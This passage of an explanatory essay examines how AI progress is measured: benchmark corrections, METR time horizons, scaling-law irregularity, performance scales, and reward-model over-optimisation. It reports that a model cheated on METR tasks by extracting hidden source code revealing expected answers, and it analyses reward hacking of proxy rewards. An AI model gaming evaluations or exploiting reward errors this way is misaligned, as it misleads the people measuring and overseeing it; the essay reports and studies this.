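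The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements. On the day of the release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the new version as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, with Anthropic's Fable 5 in the lead. A comparison between an old model's score on the first version and Fable 5's score on the second would mix two changes. To separate them, we need the old model's score on both versions:

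total change = (old model on new version − old model on old version) + (new model on new version − old model on new version).

If an old model scored 40% on the first version and 52% on the second, and a new model scored 70% on the second, comparing the old model's first score with the new model's score would show a gain of 30 points. Of these, 12 would come from the corrections and 18 from the better model. Epoch AI tested a selection of older models on the new version, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

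The first bracket can mix the effect of the new answer key with the change in difficulty from removing problems. Evaluators can isolate the effect of the new key by scoring both versions on the 338 problems that remain. Rerunning the model may change its answers by chance, so regrading its original answers is cleaner where the question hasn't changed.

### When the long tasks run out

Percentages stop at 100, so a benchmark that models have nearly solved can't show much further progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker run by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits the curve

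probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

to the model's results, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula sets no upper limit on the horizon. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in the collection, the 50% point lies beyond the data and the estimated horizon depends heavily on β. The table gives the horizon for an invented collection whose longest task takes eight hours.

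| Success at eight-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 60% | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours | 128 hours |
| 90% | 72 hours | 648 hours |

METR's collection has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 took eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. Expanding the collection from 170 to 228 tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

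In March, METR (2026) explained that it had just corrected its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve too shallow. This lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which exaggerated progress. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

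The estimates had become sensitive to failures on trivial tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-rated model, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, although the altered results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on these tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the task length at which it predicted 50% success.

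Noise in the task lengths probably inflated the figure too. METR found that about 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are more likely to be too long, for the same reason that record scores are too high. Using SIMEX, the method that adds noise and extrapolates back to zero noise, METR reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It put the likely reduction at 25% to 40% but warned against relying on these numbers, because adding the same amount of noise to the data sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The correction hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

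These corrections all make the recent trend less steep, rather than removing an apparent slowdown. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, often a factor of two in either direction. METR (2026) also published a note in which one of the method's main authors warns that many people overstate the method's precision.

Cheating made the problem worse in June. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

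| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the lowest figure suggests a stall and the highest suggests a more than twentyfold increase. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could have. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both assumptions but leaves no results for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

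METR (2026) called its task collection nearly saturated in a February progress report, and since May the tracker has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A chart that omitted those values would stop rising at 16 hours however much the models improved.

Equal steps in task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved at a constant rate would pass quickly through the first interval and then appear to slow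 down.

### Longer tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version of its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. This is evidence that models kept improving beyond what the old tasks could measure.

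The models did less well at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, a weak result at one time does not show that progress has plateaued. If every model fails a test, or every model passes it, the scores cannot show whether models are improving.

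Benchmarks may also hide slower progress in ordinary work because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the real research tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of tasks AI could handle there at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart would predict.

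OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the company's own data more favourably. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Both accounts can be right. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and apply METR's curve, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are only a rough guide because they are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the data.

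Internal data avoid the problem of exhausted benchmarks, but they could understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks. Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Irregular scores at larger scale

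Some benchmarks don't produce a smooth curve even when models have plenty of room to improve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to test language models in 2024. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 tasks (39%), meaning that the score followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed version of the models' loss on ordinary text.

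The paper doesn't give a numerical threshold for "predictable". Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, tested how much this mattered by having OpenAI's o3 model classify the same 46 plots. He used three prompts, the first of them strict, and ran the second twice. The table shows how many plots o3 called predictable.

| Original class | Plots | Strict prompt | Second prompt, run 1 | Second prompt, run 2 | Third prompt |
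|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 18 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Noisy | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Changes direction | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sudden improvement | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gets worse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trend | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 23 |

The predictable share ranges from 7% to 65%, so Robertson is right that 39% is not a precise figure. But his raters were versions of one AI model, and the same prompt gave 24 predictable plots in one run and 30 in another. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much human experts would disagree. The raters never counted any of the 13 plots where performance got worse or showed no trend as predictable, so it is hard to attribute all the irregularity to labelling.

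Measurement problems could still explain some of those 13. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both the 2024 data and a later dataset from Magnusson and colleagues, and found that three had different trends in the two datasets. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the later dataset because the models' losses were too similar, but the trend was easier to see in the 2024 data, which covered a wider range of losses. The trend for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in the 2024 data but was clean in the later dataset, where the questions had more answer choices.

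The text used to measure loss can matter as much as the task. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on web text, models trained on one collection did better at a given loss than models trained on the other. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, so the apparent scaling advantage came from the choice of text used to measure loss.

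In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that loss tracks capability closely if developers keep the training data fixed, even when they change the model's size or design. They also note that carefully chosen metrics make scaling on individual tasks more regular, but not fully regular.

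## How the choice of performance scale changes the shape of a curve

A curve can flatten on one scale and steepen on another even when every score is exact. Suppose three successive models answer 90%, 99% and 99.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy rises by 9 points and then by only 0.9, so progress seems to be slowing. But each model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the one before, and the number of correct answers per mistake rises from 9 to 99 to 999. Correcting for noise can't settle which description is right, because they all follow from the same results.

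If a new performance scale keeps the models in the same order, a decline remains a decline and a completely flat stretch stays flat. But the curvature can change, and so can any forecast made by extending a straight line.

### Step accuracy and task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. They consider a task with many steps, in which a single mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting through t steps is p^t. Setting this equal to one half gives the length that a model completes half the time:

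t = ln 0.5 / ln p

This is about 69 steps for p = 0.99, 138 for p = 0.995 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point of accuracy but multiplies the length by about ten. When mistakes are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the accuracy that a model needs for each doubling in length.

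| Steps completed half the time | Accuracy needed per step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 |

If the length of task a model can complete doubles at regular intervals, its accuracy on each step must improve by smaller and smaller amounts. Sinha and colleagues therefore see no conflict between flattening scores on short tests and the exponential growth in the time horizons METR measures.

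Converting accuracy to length also changes the effect of noise. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.99, and a test is equally likely to measure it as 0.985 or 0.995. The errors average zero, but the corresponding lengths are 46 and 138, which average 92 instead of the true 69. A model with a true accuracy of 0.999 has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a 1,000-step test, and the formula would then give it an infinite length. Measuring performance on long tasks directly is safer.

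### Accuracy during a long task

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any reasoning. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 versions of the task.

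All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%, about 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by turn 15. For that share to fall below 50%, average accuracy per turn must be less than about 95.5%. Applying the formula to first-turn accuracy would therefore have greatly overestimated the length.

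Part of the explanation may be that the first turn is easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. When Sinha and colleagues tested the operations separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding two numbers, but slowly got worse at keeping a running total.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The researchers compared each new total with the model's own previous total, so an old mistake carried forward didn't count as a new one. To find out why accuracy fell, they changed the record of the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation causes some of the decline. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier ones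 are in the conversation, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept about the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so early. That measure counts only runs without a mistake, so there are no earlier mistakes to influence the model. Self-conditioning causes mistakes to cluster after the first one, which lowers the average accuracy over a long run. Using that average in the formula would therefore make the estimated length too short, whereas using first-turn accuracy makes it too long.

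The formula also assumes that a model never repairs a mistake. If a model with p = 0.99 caught and fixed 90% of its mistakes in time, its effective error rate would be 0.1% and it could complete 693 steps instead of 69. The running-total experiment does not measure such repairs, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, because one wrong total counts as failure even if the model later recovers.

These problems invalidate the exact conversion but not the general argument. Larger models kept going for longer, and the improvement with size did not seem to diminish. But no model family had more than four sizes, which the researchers considered too few for a scaling law.

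They also measured how many numbers leading 2025 models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, this time letting them reason first. The last column shows the accuracy per addition that the independence formula implies.

| Model | Additions | Implied accuracy per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

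The longest list is 18 times as long as the shortest, but the implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. A short arithmetic test would probably have shown four models tied near 100%.

### The price of each gain

Toby Ord takes a much less favourable view of scaling in *The Scaling Paradox*, his essay for Forethought. One of his examples is a chart OpenAI published for its o1 model, in which accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If 1 unit of compute gives 50% accuracy and each tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 50% to 60% takes 9 more units, while going from 70% to 80% takes 900 more.

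Ord points out that computer scientists usually regard needing exponentially more resources for linear gains as a sign that a method is working by brute force. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute. He cites estimates that more efficient algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. But in his account they reduce it by the same factor at every point on the curve, so the next gain still requires multiplying compute by the same amount.

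The earlier example, in which cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute, also comes from his essay. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so accuracy doubles. Another reasonable measure is the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next word fragment, which is e^(−loss) when the loss uses natural logarithms. This probability rises from about 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold increase for the same compute. The increase in compute is still enormous, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

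Both arguments can be right, because Sinha and colleagues consider how much an accuracy gain is worth, while Ord considers how much compute it takes. Suppose the error rate per step is proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is compute. Raising per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.995 then takes 1,024 times as much compute and doubles the task length from 69 steps to 138. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more a 138-step task is worth than a 69-step one.

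More generally, let the length grow as C^α and its value as the length to the power β. Then

value ∝ C^(αβ)

and the returns to compute diminish whenever αβ is less than 1. With α = 0.1, the value would have to grow faster than the tenth power of length to avoid diminishing returns. Switching from accuracy to length makes the curve bend upwards against the logarithm of compute, but it still bends downwards against compute itself.

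Actual task lengths seem to have grown faster than this example suggests. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's estimate that they doubled every seven months, and Ord cites an estimate that training compute grew fourfold each year, or about 2.2-fold in seven months. Together these figures imply an α of about 0.86. Counting better algorithms as extra compute raises the annual growth to twelvefold and lowers α to about 0.48. These figures are very rough because training methods changed at the same time, so they don't establish what compute alone would have achieved. But at α = 0.86, a task's value would only have to grow slightly faster than its length for the returns to compute to increase.

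Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of a task is a reasonable guide to its value because people are often paid for their time. Ord also allows that financial returns could rise much faster than technical measures of quality. This would not make the technical gains any cheaper, but he thinks it could justify very large investments and explain why a few companies each spend as much as they can.

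### Scales that combine benchmarks

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a method from exam research called item response theory, which assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the available scores at once. A model with nearly 100% on an easy benchmark can then still rise on the index by doing better on a hard one.

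The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and changing them doesn't alter the shape of a curve. Epoch AI originally placed GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, though the model hadn't changed. The more serious objection is that the formula determines which steps count as equal. The table shows a model series that gains one unit of C each year, tested on a benchmark with D = 2 and a = 1.

| Year | Score | C | e^C | ln C |
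|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 73% | 3 | 20.1 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 88% | 4 | 54.6 | 1.39 |

Progress is steady when measured by C, accelerates when measured by e^C and slows when measured by ln C. Rewriting the formula in terms of e^C or ln C gives exactly the same predicted scores, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one scale over another.

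A unit of C has a concrete meaning on any one benchmark, where it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. But that factor is 2.7 on a benchmark with a = 1 and 7.4 on one with a = 2. Even if it were the same everywhere, doubling the odds of passing a test would not necessarily double a model's usefulness.

The mix of benchmarks also affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a new model improves by two units in mathematics and not at all in writing. An index that gives mathematics a quarter of the weight would rise by about half a unit, and one that gives it three quarters would rise by one and a half. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when developers were introducing reasoning models and evaluators were adding many harder benchmarks in mathematics and coding. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the change in benchmarks, though how much is hard to say.

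The index is still useful for comparing models that have taken different tests, and it avoids the flattening that a 100% limit would cause. Its ranking of two models is much more reliable than a claim that one improvement was twice as large as another.

### Separating model size from other differences

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used a more detailed version of this method to study the effect of model size. They analysed 4,281 models, each tested on six benchmarks, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In the analysis, the chance of a correct answer depends on a general ability that affects every question and a separate ability for each benchmark. Both are latent, meaning that researchers infer them from patterns in the answers.

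Models of different sizes also differ in other ways. Many of the entries are modified copies of a few originals, and contributors use different data and methods. If the small models happened to be better trained, they would score well for their size, and scaling would look weaker than it is. Hardy and colleagues therefore controlled for who submitted each model and how its developers adjusted it after the main training.

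With these controls, a tenfold increase in parameters raised general ability by 1.05 units. On a question with a weight of 1 for general ability, this would raise a 50% chance of success to about 74%. The relationship was weaker without the controls. Hardy and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the leaderboard, but purely random noise in scores doesn't flatten a slope. More likely, some of the other differences between models were correlated with size.

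The effects on the benchmark-specific abilities were much smaller.

| Ability | Change with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|
| General ability | 1.05 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 0.52 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard school mathematics) | 0.13 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.07 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.04 |
| BBH (varied difficult tasks) | −0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 |

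The near-zero figures for GPQA and BBH don't establish that size has diminishing returns in complex reasoning, although Hardy and colleagues interpret them that way. The figures describe what size adds beyond its effect on general ability, and a larger model should still answer more GPQA questions correctly because its general ability is higher. The regression also assumes that every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, so it can't show whether the gains are shrinking.

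The effect of model size was much less consistent in the raw scores. Across benchmarks, contributors, designs and types of training, its standard deviation was 94% of its average. If the effects follow a bell curve, larger models would do worse in about one in seven of these settings. Hardy and colleagues summarise this as a reliability of 0.53, where 1 would mean that the effect is the same everywhere. They report 0.97 for general ability, but caution that the two figures aren't directly interchangeable. They calculated the 0.97 by repeating the analysis on random selections of questions, so it is stronger evidence that the choice of questions hardly mattered than that all model families scale alike.

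Ranking models by general ability instead of the leaderboard average also changed which models ranked highest, which matters for charts of record scores. The rankings as a whole remained similar, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% for general ability.

An estimate of the effect of model size should control for the contributor, because otherwise it will include the effect of the contributor's training data. Someone choosing a model should keep that effect in, since better training data improves a model in ways that users will notice. Even with the control, these are observational results from openly shared models, and the labels describing their training are of uncertain quality.

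### Choosing a scale for a purpose

A performance scale is justified for a particular use if equal steps on it matter equally for that use. Loss is a good scale for text compression because it determines how much space the compressed text needs. Reducing the loss by 0.1 saves the same space per word fragment whether the loss starts at 3 or 2, so a flattening loss curve means the savings really are shrinking.

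A scale that produces a straight line may make forecasting easier, but that alone doesn't justify using it, because equal steps along the scale need not be equally valuable. The same improvement in the same model can make performance flatten in one job and accelerate in another. The table assumes that each question or step succeeds independently of the others.

| Job and measure | 99% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy | 99.99% accuracy |
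|---|---|---|---|
| Answering 10,000 separate questions: mistakes | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Completing a 69-step task, with a check at the end and a fresh start after any failure: average attempts | 2.00 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Working without checks: steps completed half the time | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |

For separate questions, the first improvement prevents 90 mistakes and the second only 9. For the 69-step task, the first nearly halves the number of attempts needed, and the second makes little difference. A business that can check and repeat its work would therefore have little reason to pay for the second improvement, but it could be worth far more than the first to a business that needs thousands of steps completed without supervision.

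## What noise in a proxy reward can and cannot explain

Developers train a reward model on a limited number of comparisons, so its scores contain errors. Choosing the answers with the highest scores also favours answers whose errors happen to be positive (the winner's curse again), so the proxy reward overstates how good the chosen answers are. Simple noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly but doesn't make it fall, so it can't explain all of over-optimisation without a different kind of error.

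### A decline without random labelling mistakes

Gao and colleagues excluded several kinds of noise when they measured the rise and fall. They started from GPT-3 language models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The main one, with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. The labels were deterministic, so the answer with the higher gold score always won, however narrow the margin.

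The labels therefore contained no random mistakes, and the gold score was the truth by definition. The proxies could still be wrong, because they were smaller than the gold model and learned from a finite number of pairs. If R is the gain in gold reward over the starting average, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier peak. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at

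d = α / (2β)

with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

After peaking, the gold reward falls back to its starting level when d reaches twice its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 2.7 times that value for reinforcement learning.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gain then peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, or about n = 147. It is still 0.95 at n = 1,000 but drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. With constants like these, results up to n = 1,000 would show very little of the decline, so the successful prediction up to n = 60,000 is good evidence for the formula. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker, because the researchers chose it partly for how well it extrapolated.

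The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size and only β had to change, so larger proxies mainly delayed the fall. Random errors in measuring the curves would be unlikely to move the peaks in such an orderly way. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, it gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL.

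### What independent noise does

Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and that the gold reward and the error both follow bell curves. This is the same as having a noisy starting score. If we measure both rewards from their averages, an answer with proxy reward P has an expected gold reward of λP, where λ is the proxy's reliability. This holds for every value of P, including that of the best-of-n winner, so the expected gold gain is always λ times the proxy gain.

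If the gold reward and the error have equal variances, λ is 0.5 and the proxy's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41 gold standard deviations. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-10 therefore gives a proxy gain of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 and a gold gain of half that, 1.09. The gains in the table are in gold standard deviations.

| n | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain with a perfect proxy |
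|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gold gain never falls as n grows, but it flattens. Going from 10 to 100 answers adds 0.68, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.43. The gains shrink because exceptionally good answers are rare, so finding a slightly better one takes many more draws. Noise doesn't cause the flattening, because it multiplies every gain by the same factor, √λ, which is 0.71 here. With a perfect proxy, the gains would shrink in the same proportion.

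Even this flattening disappears when the gold gain is plotted against d instead of n. In every row, the gain is between 0.92 and 0.95 per unit of d, so the points lie almost on a straight line. In the best-of-n formula, independent noise would therefore reduce α and leave β close to zero.

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to noise. Suppose the proxy reward in the invented example rises by 1.5 for each unit of d. At the peak, the proxy gain is 3.0 and the gold gain is 1.0. On this interpretation, noise explains half of the difference. At n = 60,000, the proxy gain is 4.7 and the gold gain is 0.7. Noise explains 1.6 of the 4.1-point difference, and the β term explains the other 2.5. The split is only approximate for real data, because a straight line did not fit the proxy rewards well.

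Even without exact bell curves, the expected gold reward can't fall as the proxy reward rises if the independent error has a log-concave distribution, which roughly means a single hump whose tails shrink at least exponentially. Some errors don't slow the rise in gold reward at all. Wahi points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-n would choose the same answers.

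If noise were always this simple, one number would be enough to describe a proxy. Its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the same answer as the gold model, would determine how much of the possible gain it delivers:

√λ = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5)).

A proxy with 75% accuracy would deliver 71% of the gain from a perfect one, and a proxy with 60% accuracy would deliver 31%.

Real proxies don't follow this rule closely. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its training labels randomly flipped. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies. More accurate proxies generally led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy showed quite different degrees of over-optimisation.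 So even though the labelling mistakes were random, the resulting errors in the reward models did not behave like independent Gaussian noise.

### Errors that can produce a fall

Independent noise can make the gold reward fall if the noise takes extreme values often enough. A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when independent error has sufficiently heavier tails than true quality, selecting for ever higher proxy rewards eventually returns the average gold reward to its starting level. It also proves that when the error is sufficiently light-tailed, the gold reward grows without limit if quality has no upper limit.

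To see why, suppose that one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality, triggers a scoring glitch that adds an enormous bonus. These bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest one always wins. The proxy is otherwise perfect. With few draws, probably none triggers the glitch, so best-of-n picks the best answer. With thousands of draws, at least one almost certainly does, and best-of-n picks an answer of average quality that happened to get the largest bonus.

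Light-tailed errors can also make the quality of the selected answer fall if they depend on quality. Suppose 10% of answers are good and the proxy scores each of them 1. The other 90% are mediocre and usually score 0, but 1% of them score 2 by mistake and another 1% score −2. The errors average zero in both groups, and none is extreme. But only mediocre answers can score 2, so a mediocre answer is selected whenever the sample includes one with that score.

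| n | Glitches regardless of quality: gold gain in standard deviations | Errors in mediocre answers only: chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.52 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0% |

Kwa and colleagues describe a similar case in which quality follows a bell curve and the errors affect only answers within one standard deviation of the average. Under extreme optimisation, the gold reward should approach one standard deviation above the average, rather than return to the average as they state, because very high proxy rewards favour the best of the answers that contain errors. Either way, the gold reward stays limited even though much better answers exist.

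In one column, glitches unrelated to quality bring the gold reward back to where it started, while in the other, errors confined to mediocre answers take it below the start. Independent error can't take the gold reward below its starting level under best-of-n, however heavy its tails. If every answer has the same distribution of errors, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, so picking the highest score can't be worse on average than picking at random. If the gold reward does end up below its starting level under best-of-n, the proxy's errors must therefore depend on the answer.

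Heavy tails also make KL a poor limit on optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy rewards have heavy tails, a system can raise its average proxy reward by any amount while keeping KL arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Making them occur once in a thousand raises the average by at least 1 and adds only about 0.013 to KL. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 1 would add at least 0.5 to KL. A plot against KL could therefore show the proxy reward rising steeply near zero KL while the gold reward barely moved.

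Heavy tails probably don't explain the declines, at least for the reward models that researchers have examined. Kwa and colleagues tested two public ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for texts that it would score very highly. If a language model gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, while KL would rise by 13.

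This evidence is indirect because they measured the distribution of rewards rather than errors, and searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They think the decline Gao and colleagues found came from a dependence between error and quality, but they don't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's own reward models.

Gao and colleagues also expected a dependence of this kind to be the main cause. Optimisation moves a system towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy may be less accurate on them. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length stops helping or makes them worse. The proxy's error is therefore much larger for these answers than for typical ones.

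If this explanation is right, collecting new labels during optimisation should delay the fall. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In this calculation, the peak moves k times as far out, but the shortfall due to ordinary noise remains because new labels don't affect α. The prediction was not tested, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

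*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n on grade-school mathematics problems, which have definite answers. As the number of samples increased, accuracy rose and then fell under standard best-of-n, but kept rising under a selection rule called caution. This rule gives less credit to high estimates that the data don't support well, a principle known in reinforcement learning as pessimism. A grading error that affected every answer equally would be present under both rules, so the result points to errors in the proxy. Faulty grading of particular kinds of answer would need a separate check.

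### Which shapes are possible

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes that the gold reward can take as optimisation increases:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
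- It falls from the start.

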